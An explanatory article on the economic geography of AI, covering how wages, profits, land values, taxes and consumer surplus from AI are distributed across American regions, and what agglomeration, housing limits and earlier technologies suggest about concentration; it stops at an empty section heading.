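# Will the economic gains from AI concentrate in a few metropolitan regions?

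## What counts as a gain, and where a gain lands

Which parts of a country grow richer as some companies build artificial intelligence (AI) systems and many others use them is a question in economic geography, the branch of economics that studies where people produce, earn and own things. Building AI is much more geographically concentrated than using it. At the end of 2025, the San Francisco Bay Area held about 91% of the worldwide value of private generative AI companies worth at least a billion dollars each, according to Jain's *Unicorn Market Cap 2026*. Generative AI is software that produces text, images or code on request, and by late 2025 it was used by 56% of American adults, spread across the country, according to survey figures cited in *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026).

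Economists call a technology general-purpose when it changes work in most industries, as electricity did. Brookings' *Mapping the AI economy* (2025), which compares 195 American metropolitan areas, puts AI in this class. A metropolitan area, or metro, is a city plus the surrounding counties whose residents commute to it, so it is roughly one local economy. (The Bay Area contains two, San Francisco and San Jose.) If AI is general-purpose, gains can arise wherever businesses operate, including places far from any AI developer (a company that builds AI models). Whether gains stay where they arise depends on the form they take.

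### Who receives each form of gain

Wages go to workers, most of whom live in the metro where they work. Companies that develop AI pay little in wages relative to their revenue. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot Claude, had 5,300 employees in September 2026 and took in $16.3 billion in the first half of that year. That is about $3 million per employee in six months, so even very high salaries would leave most of the revenue for other recipients.

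Profits, and share-price gains from expected profits, go to shareholders wherever they live. While a company is private, its owners are mostly founders, staff and investment funds. A stock-market listing broadens ownership. Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026 and was briefly worth more than $2 trillion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). It set aside up to 20% of the offered shares for individual investors (Revell, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, 2026). Index funds, including those in workplace retirement plans, could later give many more Americans a small holding (Revell, *Anthropic makes stock market debut*, 2026).

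But ownership did not spread far on the first day. The offering raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, which amounts to less than 6% of the company, so individual investors were offered little more than 1%. Staff could sell 10% of their own shares that day, according to Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*. Workers at an AI developer are often owners too, and their share gains go to the same neighbourhoods as their salaries.

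When well-paid jobs draw people to a city, part of the gain goes to people who already own land and houses there. Hornbeck and Moretti (2019), in *Estimating Who Benefits from Productivity Growth*, measured this for American manufacturing. They compared metros by how much factory productivity grew between 1980 and 1990. To isolate the effect of productivity, they used four separate sources of variation, such as nationwide changes in the industries a city happened to have. A 1% rise in a city's factory productivity raised employment by 4.16%, annual earnings by 1.45%, rents by 1.47% and home values by 2.46%. Adjusted for the higher cost of living, renters' purchasing power rose by only 0.62%, while workers who had already bought a home gained between 1.11% and 1.60%.

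Some of the benefit also went to other cities. If Houston booms and workers move there from Dallas, labour becomes scarcer and housing cheaper in Dallas, so the people who stay gain as well. Hornbeck and Moretti estimate that 38% of the total increase in workers' purchasing power arose in other cities this way. The size of these effects may not carry over to AI, because manufacturing supplied a third of private-sector jobs at the time, while an AI developer with a few thousand staff draws in far fewer people for each dollar it earns than a manufacturer did.

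Tax revenue follows legal boundaries. A county collects property tax on a data centre (a building full of the computers that run AI) inside its borders, and California collects income tax from the engineers who live there. Federal tax on company profits goes into the national budget, so its benefits can reach any region.

When a business uses AI to lower its costs or improve its work, the gain first appears where the business is located. Competition may then force it to cut prices, which passes the gain to its customers. Otherwise the money goes to its staff or its owners, and the owners of a firm in Ohio may live in Chicago.

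The last form of gain is consumer surplus, which is what a product is worth to its users beyond what they pay for it. It doesn't show up as anyone's income, and it lands where the user is. Someone who would pay up to $30 a month for a chatbot and pays $20 has a surplus of $10 a month; on a free plan, the surplus would be the whole $30. In March 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked a sample of American users whether they would give up all AI tools for one month in exchange for a sum drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The answers imply that the average user would want $124.50. Multiplied by 115 million users and twelve months, that makes $172 billion a year. In *What is generative AI worth?*, Nguyen updates the annual figure to $183 billion in July 2026, up from $116 billion a year earlier.

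Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no systematic link between this value and living in a city, which suggests that the surplus is spread about as widely as the users are. But comparing urban with rural residents cannot show how the Bay Area differs from Cleveland. The median user wanted only about $11, so a minority of enthusiasts accounts for most of the total, and if they live near each other, the surplus is more geographically concentrated than the users are. The question was also hypothetical. Nearly half of the respondents used AI for work, so some of the $172 billion may be the same gain that their employers receive, and adding the two would count it twice.

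### An invented example: 100 dollars from Ohio

Suppose that a manufacturer in Ohio pays $100 for an AI service from a developer in the Bay Area. The amounts are invented. The developer spends $25 on salaries and $5 on local suppliers, and keeps $20 as profit. The remaining $50 goes to a cloud company, which rents out computers in a Virginia data centre. The cloud company spends $32 on chips and other equipment, $8 on the building, $5 on electricity, $1 on local wages and $1 on property tax, and keeps $3. Half of the equipment money goes to factories abroad. The other half goes to a chip designer, also in the Bay Area, which pays $4 in salaries and keeps $12 as profit.

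| Recipient | Dollars (invented) | Where the money lands |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff | 25 | Bay Area |
| Developer's local suppliers | 5 | Bay Area |
| Chip designer's staff | 4 | Bay Area |
| Equipment factories | 16 | Abroad |
| Builders of the data centre | 8 | Virginia |
| Power company | 5 | Virginia |
| Data-centre staff | 1 | Virginia |
| County government | 1 | Virginia |
| Profits of the developer, chip designer and cloud company | 35 | Government budgets and shareholders' homes |

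The Bay Area receives $66 if gains are counted by company headquarters, because $32 of the profits belong to companies based there. It receives less if they are counted by where the people who end up with the money live. If tax takes $7 of the $35 in profits and Bay Area residents own a quarter of the shares, they receive $7 of the remaining $28, and the region's total falls to $41. Virginia receives $15 under either count, though more than half of that goes to builders, whose work ends when the data centre opens.

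So far, Ohio has only paid for the service. If the service replaces clerical work that cost the manufacturer $180, the firm saves $80 after the fee. If the clerks move to other work at the same pay and the firm's owners live nearby, Ohio is $80 better off. Ohio then gets 44% of the service's $180 total value, and the Bay Area gets 23%. If the clerks find no other work, the owners still gain $80, but the clerks lose $180, so Ohio as a whole is $100 poorer. The same payment can therefore make either the Bay Area or Ohio the main winner, and it can also leave Ohio worse off than before.

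The proportions are close to those of one real developer in mid-2026. In the second quarter, Anthropic took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing capacity (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*), or about $48 for every $100 it took in. Its operating margin was 19%, according to Nolan, on a measure that excludes pay in shares. Tully also puts chips and other gear at around 80% of the cost of a data centre.

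Profit is the least certain number. Estimates by the research group Epoch AI, based on press reports, imply that in 2025 Anthropic spent about $151 on computing and $64 on staff and other costs for every $100 of revenue. Investors covered the difference, so money flowed from where they lived to data centres and Bay Area employees before any profit flowed back. The split also varies between companies and periods. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that in the last five months of 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had about $6 billion in revenue, spent $4 billion running its models for users and paid its staff $1 billion.

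### Why output and income can disagree

Two official statistics measure a local economy, and they give very different results for this example. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of what people and machines produce in an area. Personal income is what the area's residents receive. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *New and Updated County Statistics* (2022) explains that GDP is measured by place of work and personal income by place of residence. Company profits count only toward GDP, while dividends, interest and government benefits count only toward personal income.

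Commuting accounts for part of the gap. The Bureau's wage data come mainly from workplaces, so its statisticians reassign commuters' pay to the counties where they live. *Residence Adjustment*, an older text on the method, cites the Washington metro as a case where the adjustment makes a real difference, since the metro reaches from the capital into Maryland, Virginia and West Virginia. The problem largely disappears for a whole metro, because its boundary already includes most of the commuters.

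The Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Local Area Personal Income and Employment* (2024) assigns dividends to the address on the recipient's tax return. If a Bay Area company pays a dividend to a retiree in Ohio, the profit behind it counts towards Bay Area output, while the dividend counts towards Ohio income.

The gap between GDP and local income is widest in a county full of expensive machines. GDP doesn't subtract the wear on machines, so in the invented example the Virginia county's GDP would rise by about $45 (the $50 in rent less the $5 of electricity), while the data centre's staff would earn $1. Something like this happened in Foard County, Texas, which has 1,135 inhabitants. Its real GDP rose by 91% in 2020, and 81 of those percentage points came from the utilities sector, after a wind farm opened there in late 2019. That doesn't mean residents became 91% richer. Income can also rise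 while output falls. On Maui in Hawaii, GDP fell by 20.4% in 2020 as the pandemic stopped tourism, but personal income grew by 2.7% because federal relief payments more than replaced the lost earnings.

Neither statistic includes capital gains, the profit from owning something whose price goes up. When Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, investors who had paid $83 a share had gained about a third, but no regional account of output or income recorded that gain. These accounts also leave out gains from rising house prices. Both measures can therefore miss a great deal of new wealth in a region whose residents own large stakes in AI developers.

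### Measuring concentration

Large metros have more of almost everything, so a metro's share of AI activity means little until compared with its share of the population. The Bay Area had 13% of American job postings related to AI, according to Brookings, and has about 2% of the country's people. The ratio of those shares is 6.5, where 1 would mean that its share of postings matched its share of the population.

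To describe all regions at once, economists often use the Gini coefficient, a measure of unevenness that runs from 0, when all regions are equal, to 1, when one region has everything. For regions with equal populations, one adds up the gaps between every pair of regions and divides by the number of regions times their combined total. Take four regions that earn 10, 20, 30 and 40 from some activity. The six gaps are 10, 20, 30, 10, 20 and 10, which add up to 100. Four regions times a total of 100 makes 400, and 100 divided by 400 gives a Gini coefficient of 0.25. (With only four regions the highest possible value is 0.75; it approaches 1 as the number of regions grows.)

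A high level of concentration is different from a rising one. If four regions earn 1, 1, 1 and 97 from an activity, the Gini coefficient is 0.72. If they earn 5, 5, 5 and 85 a few years later, it is 0.60, so the activity is still heavily concentrated but has begun to spread. Another activity might go from 0.05 to 0.25 over the same years, becoming more concentrated even though it still looks evenly spread.

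Concentration in one industry also doesn't determine whether a country's regions are converging, meaning that poorer regions are catching up with richer ones, or diverging, meaning that they are falling further behind. An industry that makes up 1% of national income can sit entirely in one metro and barely affect the income gaps between the others. A fast-growing industry can widen the gaps between regions even as it spreads. Suppose that the four regions go from 1, 1, 1 and 97 to 10, 10, 10 and 170. The coefficient again falls from 0.72 to 0.60, and each of the smaller regions earns ten times what it did, but the gap between each of them and the leader grows from 96 to 160.

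## Why firms and skilled workers cluster, and whether AI changes that

Office space, housing and skilled staff cost more in the Bay Area than in most of the United States. A company that could build equally good AI models in Cleveland would save money by moving there, so AI developers that stay must expect the location to make them more productive. Firms and workers produce more when many others are close by, an advantage economists call agglomeration. A cluster is a place where many firms and workers in one industry are located.

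### Sharing, matching and learning

Agglomeration works through three channels, which *AI-Driven Spatial Distribution Dynamics* (2025), a working paper on Japan, calls sharing, matching and learning.

Sharing means that neighbouring firms use the same suppliers. A law firm can specialise in contracts for AI training data if it has fifty clients rather than one, and each client then gets better advice than a general lawyer could give. Egan (2026), San Francisco's chief economist, describes the city's AI industry as a stack of layers. OpenAI and Anthropic build models, companies such as Databricks and Scale supply data infrastructure, and companies such as Harvey and Perplexity build applications. Firms also share investors. A founder in San Francisco can pitch to a dozen venture capital funds (which buy stakes in young companies) in one week, and a fund can follow ten nearby companies more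 easily than ten scattered ones.

Large metros make it easier to match specialists with jobs. Suppose a researcher's skills suit one employer in ten. The chance that at least one employer is a good fit is 27% in a town with three possible employers and 96% in a metro with thirty. A specialist whose company fails can also find another job in the metro without moving, which makes it less risky to join a young company.

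Learning is the hardest channel to measure because nobody records who learned what from whom. The economist Alfred Marshall wrote in 1890 that where a trade clusters, its mysteries are "as it were in the air". *Marshall meets Bartik* (Murata and Nakajima, 2026) tests this idea using 9,178 moves by the most productive 5% of American inventors between 1977 and 2009. Good inventors may move to places that are already on the rise, so the paper uses state income taxes as an outside cause of moves. For example, when New Jersey raises taxes on high earners, some inventors move to Santa Clara, California, for a reason unrelated to conditions there.

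One additional top inventor raised patenting by the area's existing inventors by 6%. The increase was 4% among those who neither worked for the newcomer's organisation nor had patented with the newcomer, so knowledge seems to reach people with no formal tie to the newcomer. But the 6% cannot hold in the largest clusters. One area received 81 top inventors in a single year, and 81 increases of 6% would multiply its patenting more than a hundredfold. The estimate makes more sense for an average area, which received one such inventor about every two and a half years.

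### How much a larger cluster adds

A simple formula summarises all three channels:

output per worker = A × S^α

S is the number of people nearby who work in the same field, and A is everything else that affects output, such as the worker's own skill. The exponent α is an elasticity, so if the cluster grows by 1%, each worker's output grows by about α%.

The best-known estimate comes from *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (Moretti, 2021), which followed 109,846 inventors through American patents filed between 1971 and 2007. The ten largest clusters held 69% of American inventors in computer science, 77% in semiconductors and 59% in biology. The paper compared the same inventor's patenting in clusters of different sizes and found an elasticity of 0.0676. This means that doubling a cluster's size raises each member's output by 4.8%, a tenfold increase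 raises it by 17%, and a hundredfold increase raises it by 37%.

These gains also help keep a cluster where it is. An engineer who left a cluster of 1,000 for a city with only 10 people in her field would lose 27% of her output. All 1,000 might do just as well elsewhere if they moved together, but none of them gains by moving first.

A correlation between cluster size and patenting could arise because ambitious inventors choose big clusters. The decline of Eastman Kodak, the camera and film company in Rochester, New York, helps to show whether cluster size itself affects patenting. Digital photography destroyed much of Kodak's business after 1996, and Rochester's high-tech cluster shrank by about half. Moretti studied Rochester inventors outside Kodak and photography, whose work digital cameras did not directly harm. By 2007 their patenting had fallen by about a fifth relative to inventors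 in other cities. The elasticity of 0.0676 implies a fall of less than 5% when a cluster halves, so the loss of Kodak probably hurt these inventors in other ways too, such as by weakening the local economy.

Wiebe (2026), in a comment accepted by the *American Economic Review*, found errors in both of Moretti's more general tests of causation. The first was meant to show what happens when an inventor moves, but its statistical model didn't use the change in cluster size that a move brings. The second used changes in the number of inventors in other cities, but a coding error mixed up the cities. Once these errors are corrected, neither test finds an effect distinguishable from zero. Wiebe adds that errors in the data on who moved could also hide a real effect.

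In *Moretti replication published in AER*, a post about the comment, Wiebe lists eight smaller problems. Correcting them has mixed effects on the findings. After one correction, the link between cluster size and patenting is much stronger in large clusters than in small ones. After another, patents from larger clusters receive fewer citations, which suggests lower quality. His ten criticisms do not include the Rochester case. The evidence that clusters cause invention now comes mainly from that city and from newer work such as Murata and Nakajima's. The estimate of 4.8% per doubling of cluster size is best read as a correlation.

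### How scarce housing turns productivity into land value

Even if being close to others raises output, not everyone moves to the same city, because as a city grows, traffic slows and firms and households compete for the same land. *Urban growth and its aggregate implications* (Duranton and Puga, 2023) presents a model in which existing residents also use planning rules to limit their city's growth, so that commuting and housing costs do not outweigh what they gain from agglomeration.

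Economists use the idea of spatial equilibrium, in which people keep moving until higher costs in a place offset its higher pay. Suppose a new technology raises pay in a city by $10,000 a year, and everyone rents an identical home. If builders can add homes cheaply, people move in for the higher pay and rents barely rise. Employers then have more workers to choose from, so pay gradually falls back towards the level elsewhere.

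If the city allows no new homes, outsiders can move in only by outbidding current residents. Rents rise until they are $10,000 a year higher, when outsiders no longer have a reason to come. Tenants end up no better off than before, and landlords collect the whole gain. For a buyer who wants a 5% annual return, the extra $10,000 in rent makes a home worth $200,000 more.

Hornbeck and Moretti found that both earnings and rents rose, which suggests that most cities fall between these two cases. The Bay Area is close to the second. *The Economic Implications of Housing Supply* (Glaeser and Gyourko, 2018) reports that higher productivity there now leads mainly to higher house prices, with few extra homes or workers. The problem is wider than California. The United States had 36 million homes in 1950 and added 50 million over the next three decades, but growth then slowed by more than a third,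 according to Glaeser and Gyourko (2025). They blame tighter supply, because prices rose while construction fell, and stronger demand would have raised both.

High rents keep some workers out more than others. *Why Has Regional Income Convergence in the U.S. Declined* (Ganong and Shoag, 2015) compared lawyers and janitors in the New York area (New York, New Jersey and Connecticut) with those in five Deep South states.

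| Advantage of working in the New York area | 1960 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers, before housing costs | 42% | 45% |
| Lawyers, after housing costs | 41% | 37% |
| Janitors, before housing costs | 85% | 32% |
| Janitors, after housing costs | 68% | −6% |

In 2010, housing took 21% of a New York lawyer's income and 52% of a janitor's. A lawyer could still gain by moving north, but a janitor would lose. Ganong and Shoag find that, across the country, skilled workers kept moving to places with high incomes, while unskilled workers began moving to places with lower pay and cheap housing.

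This change in migration could explain why poorer states stopped catching up with richer ones. In Ganong and Shoag's model, migration raises pay in the poor regions that workers leave and lowers it where they arrive. Incomes converged by 1.8% a year between 1880 and 1980, and at less than half that rate between 1990 and 2010. To test whether housing rules were responsible, Ganong and Shoag measured how strictly each state regulates building by counting state appeals court decisions that mention land use. Convergence continued among lightly regulated states and mostly stopped among the others. This pattern did not appear when they used a count of all court cases instead. They also ranked states by their land-use cases in 1965, before the slowdown began, and found that convergence weakened after 1985 only in states that already tended to regulate.

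Conversable Economist's *Why Has US Regional Convergence Declined* (2018) presents both Ganong and Shoag's account and an alternative from the economist Elisa Giannone, who attributes the decline in convergence to technology that raised the pay of highly skilled workers. Ganong and Shoag regard such explanations as complementary to theirs. If both explanations are right, more housing in rich cities would restore only part of the lost convergence.

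Ganong and Shoag assume that newcomers lower local pay, whereas agglomeration means that newcomers to a cluster make each other more productive. Both can happen in the same city, since an extra AI researcher may help other researchers while an extra janitor competes with other janitors. Cheaper homes in the Bay Area would then let more people share in the region's gains, but they might not narrow the gaps between regions, because the places those people left might fall further behind.

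Estimates of national losses from housing limits range from almost nothing to a great deal. In *Housing Constraints and Spatial Misallocation* (2019), Hsieh and Moretti modeled 220 metros and concluded that the limits had reduced American growth by 36% between 1964 and 2009. They also wrote that GDP in 2009 would have been 3.7% higher if New York, San Francisco and San Jose had regulated building as the median city does. The economist Bryan Caplan showed that these numbers are inconsistent in *Hsieh-Moretti on Housing Regulation*, on the blog Bet On It. Compounded over 45 years, the higher growth rate would have made GDP 14% higher. Hsieh and Moretti confirmed the mistake.

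In a later published comment with the same title as the paper, Greaney (2026) tried to reproduce the result and found instead that looser rules would lower output. He traced the discrepancy to errors in the original code. He also showed that the model's result depends on the unit used to count population, which should make no difference. With that flaw removed, looser rules raise output, but by about a hundredth of the published effect, or a few hundredths of a percent of GDP. Hsieh rejected an earlier version of the critique in a referee report, which Caplan published in *Hsieh Replies to Greaney* on Bet On It.

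In Duranton and Puga's model, holding New York and Los Angeles to the size of Chicago would displace 18.9 million people and cut average real income by 3.4%. These figures come from the working-paper version, as reported in Marginal Revolution's *Urban growth and its aggregate implications* (2020). The gain from enlarging the two cities may not equal the loss from shrinking them. None of these national totals affects the comparison of lawyers and janitors, which comes directly from data on pay and housing costs.

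### How AI could strengthen clusters

The argument that AI will tighten clusters starts with the few people who can build the most capable models. At Moretti's elasticity, doubling a cluster's size adds about $2,900 a year to the output of someone who produces $60,000, and about $48,000 for someone who produces $1 million. Rent does not rise in proportion to a person's output, so the more productive person can easily afford to stay. This argument assumes that AI researchers learn from their neighbours at least as much as earlier inventors did, and that skilled people limit what a developer can achieve more than computing power does.

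Secrecy could strengthen the effect. When researchers publish a method, a reader in Toronto learns as much from the paper as a reader in Palo Alto. But competing AI developers keep many of their methods secret, and unpublished knowledge spreads through conversation and job changes. California law makes those job changes easier by voiding most contract terms that bar staff from joining a competitor.

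*Innovation, Spillovers and Economic Geography* (2025) presents a mathematical model of two regions where researchers compete to improve products, and the outcome depends on how far knowledge travels. Cheaper trade at first draws activity into one region. If most knowledge passes freely between the regions, activity later spreads out again completely. If most of it stays local, researchers have a further reason to cluster. Secrecy would help keep AI knowledge local, provided that rivals elsewhere cannot work out a method from the finished product or hire one person who knows it. The paper leaves tests against real data to future work.

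Large funding rounds are a weaker reason for tighter clustering, because investors with billions at stake don't always insist on being near the companies they finance. Microsoft, which is based near Seattle, put billions into OpenAI in San Francisco. Distance probably matters more for a company's first small investment, when an investor has little to judge except the founders.

For companies that only use AI, automating a clerk's work saves more in New York than in rural Ohio, because the clerk earns more in New York but an AI subscription costs the same everywhere. The economist Hedtrich, who co-wrote a January 2026 article on how information technology changed city labour markets, therefore expects AI's effects to be "particularly pronounced in expensive cities", the American Economic Association reports.

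It is unclear whether that would help or hurt those cities. AI exposure, the share of work tasks that AI could do or speed up, does not distinguish workers whom AI helps from those it replaces. AEI's *AI and American Dynamism* reports that exposure is highest among coastal knowledge workers and gives two readings of this pattern. Automation may now spare the regions that lost factory jobs earlier, or those regions may miss out on AI's benefits and fall further behind. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026), which uses about 5 million job postings, likewise finds exposed work concentrated in Beijing's dense core.

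If AI mostly replaces workers, those who keep their jobs in a large city could also become less productive as others leave. *Cognitive Hubs and Spatial Redistribution* (Rossi-Hansberg, Sarte and Schwartzman, 2026) estimates that a worker's productivity in nonroutine cognitive jobs, such as management and engineering, depends on the city's total employment and on the share of its workers who hold similar jobs. In *The 1970s gave us industrial decline. A.I. could bring something worse*, Frey (2025) warns that cities risk underestimating AI, as manufacturing towns once underestimated new technology.

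### How AI could weaken clusters

Goff argues in *Cities Sell Knowledge AI Sells It* that AI will spread work out, even though earlier technologies often concentrated it. The telephone and the internet connected people who were far apart, but someone with the knowledge still had to be at the other end. An AI model can supply the knowledge without that person, so a worker in a small town can get advice that once required experienced colleagues nearby.

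His main evidence is a 2023 study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond of about 5,000 customer-support agents who received an AI assistant. Their productivity rose by 14% on average and by 34% among novices, while experienced agents hardly improved. The assistant had apparently learned what the best agents did, and novices could pick this up from it as they would from a good colleague.

This works for knowledge that is already in an AI model, but it does much less for a researcher who wants to know what a rival company tried last week. Goff accepts that research may be an exception, citing a study by Lin, Frey and Wu of 20 million papers and 4 million patent applications. It found that remote teams were consistently less likely to achieve breakthroughs than teams working in one place. AI could therefore make ordinary office work less clustered without dispersing the people who build AI.

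Goff also believes that agglomeration was weakening before AI. City workers earn more than rural workers, partly because people with high earning power choose cities. Butts, Jaworski and Kitchens corrected for this and found that the American urban wage premium fell from 16.2% in 1950 to about 5% in 2010. Without such a correction, other researchers put it above 35% in 2010. Goff also cites David Autor, a labour economist, who found that the premium in large cities fell by two-thirds between 1990 and 2015 for workers without a college degree but stayed much higher for graduates. These results fit Ganong and Shoag's account, since a city can attract better-paid people without making each of them more productive.

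Remote work gives people less reason to live near their employer. Knowledge at Wharton's *Cities Can't Afford to Fight the Last War* argues that remote work has permanently damaged the tax base that cities built on commuters. But Glaeser (2026), in *Will New Transportation Technologies Increase Urban Density*, expects self-driving cars to make large, dense cities more attractive, because people there spend more time travelling, as long as the cars don't add too much traffic. He also expects regulation and existing infrastructure to slow any change in Europe and the United States.

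AI may also let smaller teams do the work of larger ones. A company of five has fewer specialist posts to fill than a company of fifty, so it gains less from a large local labour market. Its employees may gain more, because small young companies often fail and a worker in a large cluster can find another job nearby. Smaller teams would therefore favour dispersal only if the company's needs outweigh those of its staff.

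If AI systems take over much of AI research, developers will need fewer human researchers, and the number of specialists nearby will matter less. Progress would then depend mainly on computing power, which developers can rent from distant data centres. Employment in the Bay Area could shrink, but profits would still go to the owners, many of whom live there. Goff sets aside the extreme version of this scenario, in which AI rapidly replaces human labour in all economically relevant tasks.

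For the less extreme case, Goff predicts a weaker link between city size and GDP per person. GDP per person rises with city size by a formula like the one for clusters, with an exponent that studies usually put between 0.05 and 0.10. He expects the exponent to fall by at least 0.01 between 2025 and 2035. A fall from 0.07 to 0.06 would reduce the advantage of a city ten times larger from 17% to 15%, a small change for a decade. He also suggests a test economists could run now. Young workers usually gain most from living in a large city, partly because they have the most to learn from others. If AI is replacing that kind of learning, their big-city pay advantage should be smaller in industries with high AI exposure.

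## Where the gains from earlier technologies went

Economists are still mostly forecasting AI's effect on regional incomes, but they have had decades to measure the effects of earlier technologies. For each one, it is useful to compare where companies made it, how fast others adopted it, and where incomes rose.

### Electricity and cars

A few companies in a few places made most American electrical equipment. General Electric's main works were in Schenectady, New York, and Westinghouse's were near Pittsburgh. The use of electricity spread slowly. Thomas Edison's first public power station in New York opened in 1882, but electric motors did not drive half of the machinery in American factories until about 1920. In the mid-1930s, roughly nine in ten city homes had electricity, compared with one in ten farms. Power companies saw little profit in running lines to scattered farmhouses, and many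 farms waited until federal loans paid for the lines. Electricity created most of its value in the factories and homes that used it, and making the equipment did not make Schenectady one of the country's richest cities.

Cars gave the Detroit area a much bigger lead. The city's population grew from fewer than 300,000 in 1900 to almost 1.6 million in 1930. Car use spread across the country within a generation, reaching about one car for every five Americans by 1930, but much of the industry's pay and profit went to southeastern Michigan.

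Detroit's lead did not last. The city's population peaked at about 1.85 million in 1950 and had fallen to about 640,000 by 2020. Carmakers moved plants to the suburbs and then to cheaper states, foreign rivals took sales, and machines replaced assembly workers. Some residents moved to the suburbs, but the metro as a whole had about 4.4 million people in both 1970 and 2020, while the population of the United States grew by more than 60%. General Motors and Ford kept their headquarters in the area throughout. A metro can therefore keep an industry's leading companies and still lose much of the income the industry once brought.

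### A century of convergence, and its end

While Detroit rose and fell, poorer states were catching up with richer ones. Ganong and Shoag found that income gaps between states closed by 1.8% a year from 1880 to 1980, a slow rate at which half of a gap closes in about 39 years. *The Case for Growth Centers* (Atkinson, Muro and Whiton, 2019) links the postwar part of this process to technologies that let manufacturers operate outside the Midwest and Northeast: the national telephone network, interstate highways, air travel and air conditioning. Mass producers competed mainly on cost, so when wages and land became expensive in the old industrial cities, they expanded in cheaper places such as Tennessee, which helped incomes there catch up but hurt Detroit.

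Poorer places stopped catching up with richer ones after 1980. In *Skill-Biased Technical Change and Regional Convergence*, Giannone (2017) finds that wages in poorer cities caught up with those in richer ones by 1.4% a year between 1940 and 1980, but not at all between 1980 and 2010. Ganong and Shoag found virtually no convergence among states in the years before the 2008 recession.

Giannone's main explanation is skill-biased technical change, meaning new technology that raises employers' demand for graduates more than for other workers. If computers raise graduates' pay and graduates live mostly in rich cities, those cities pull ahead even when everyone uses the same computers. In her model, which allows workers to move between cities, this cause accounts for much of the change in wage gaps. Ganong and Shoag's housing explanation also fits the change in who moves.

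Trade is a third possible cause. Competition from Chinese imports closed factories in many manufacturing towns. Among equally exposed cities, those with many graduates attracted more of them and paid them better, while those with few graduates lost some of them. But convergence had begun to fail in the 1980s, before the main surge in Chinese imports in the 1990s and 2000s, so this competition may have worsened the problem but could not have started it.

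The explanations have different implications for AI. If skill bias is the main cause, the outcome depends on whether AI makes graduates more valuable or replaces their work. If housing is the main cause, much of the gain from a Bay Area boom will go to landowners. If the China shock is the better guide, the places most at risk are those whose economies depend on one kind of work exposed to AI.

*Re-examining Regional Income Convergence* (Rinz and Voorheis, 2023) compares each percentile of a state's incomes with the same percentile nationally. It finds that states' incomes have diverged within the top 20% since 1969, and that the top 1% alone accounts for more than half of the total divergence. A typical worker in a poor state has therefore fallen behind much less than the state's average income has. Large incomes from owning or running AI companies would add to the top of the distribution,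 where states are already diverging.

Recent data on regional income gaps are mixed. In September 2025 the Becker Friedman Institute, an economics centre at the University of Chicago, wrote that income gaps between states had stopped narrowing. But S&P Global's *Picture This* (2025) reports that the South's median household income caught up with the Midwest's in 2024, at $76,300, for the first time since the survey began in 2005. Incomes in the South had grown by 4.7% a year since 2019, but they had grown just as fast in the West, the richest region at $92,800, so the South did not narrow that gap.

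Total output also grew fastest in the Southwest between early 2020 and late 2023, and slowest in the Mideast, which includes New York and Pennsylvania. The Congressional Research Service's *Regional Economic Performance Since the Pandemic* puts Florida's growth at 19.9% and North Dakota's at 0.5%. Some of Florida's growth came from people moving there, which raises a state's output without necessarily making anyone richer.

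Mappr, a maps website that summarises official figures, reports that income per person in 2025 was $54,531 in Mississippi and $116,121 in the District of Columbia, and calls the gap the largest in more than two decades. But a gap in dollars grows with inflation even if the ratio stays the same, and the District is a city, so it is a poor comparison for a state. Mississippi's figure is 71% of the national average.

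Kemeny and Storper argue that regional inequality in the United States has alternately narrowed and widened over the long run. If they are right, neither the century in which poorer regions caught up nor the decades since 1980 can serve as a normal baseline for judging AI.

### Computers and the internet

Personal computers spread through American workplaces in the 1980s and 1990s, just as convergence was failing. When a city gains graduates, their pay advantage over other workers normally shrinks, because employers have more of them to choose from. Beaudry, Doms and Lewis (2013) compared metros between 1980 and 2000 and found that this didn't happen during the switch to computers. They argue that extra graduates led local firms to adopt computers sooner, which raised the demand for graduates again. Cities that already had many graduates therefore got the new technology earlier, and their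 graduates kept their pay advantage.

Many people expected the internet to spread economic gains to remote places by connecting them cheaply to customers and suppliers. In *The Internet and Local Wages*, Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein (2012) tested this for the years from 1995, when few businesses were online, to 2000, when most large ones were.

In the working-paper version, revised in 2010, Forman and colleagues used a commercial survey of 86,879 workplaces with more than 100 employees. They separated basic internet use, such as email and web browsing, from advanced use, which meant at least two substantial applications in areas such as purchasing, customer service or planning software. They then calculated the share of workplaces with advanced use in each of 2,743 counties and compared it with local wage growth, allowing for differences in education, population, migration and other traits.

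Across all counties, the effect was tiny. The average county had advanced use in 8.9% of workplaces, which was associated with about a quarter of a percentage point of extra wage growth over five years, a period in which wages grew by about 20%. The result was very different in the 163 counties that had more than 150,000 people in 1990 and were in the top quarter for income, education and the share of firms in computer-intensive industries. These counties made up 6% of the total and held 42% of the population.

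| 1995 to 2000 | The 163 leading counties | The other 2,580 counties |
|---|---|---|
| Average wage growth | 28.6% | 20.5% |
| Part linked to advanced internet use | 6.5 points | 0.2 points |

Forman and colleagues estimate that advanced use explains more than half of the difference in wage growth between the two groups. Employment also grew by an extra 2.7 percentage points in the leading counties. The pattern held without San Francisco or without Santa Clara County, the heart of Silicon Valley, where wages rose by more than 80%.

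Counties that would later be heavy users showed no unusual wage growth between 1991 and 1995. The gap appeared in 1996, just as businesses began to invest, which is evidence against the possibility that rich counties would have pulled ahead in the boom anyway. The paper also tested the effect using outside influences on adoption, such as the number of programmers a county's firms employed elsewhere. In three of four such tests, the leading counties still showed an extra gain. These results make a causal effect likely, though the late 1990s were exceptional.

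Advanced systems needed skilled people to install and run them, and wages rose where such people were already scarce. Kalamazoo, Michigan, one of the 163 counties, was a heavy user, yet its wages grew less than average. The paper found no link between use and wages across the old industrial belt. The data could not show whether the gains went only to computer specialists or to graduates generally. The wages were also not adjusted for rents, so landowners may have ended up with some of the money. But the leading counties still had their gains in 2005, well after the dot-com crash.

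### The technology hubs before and after 2020

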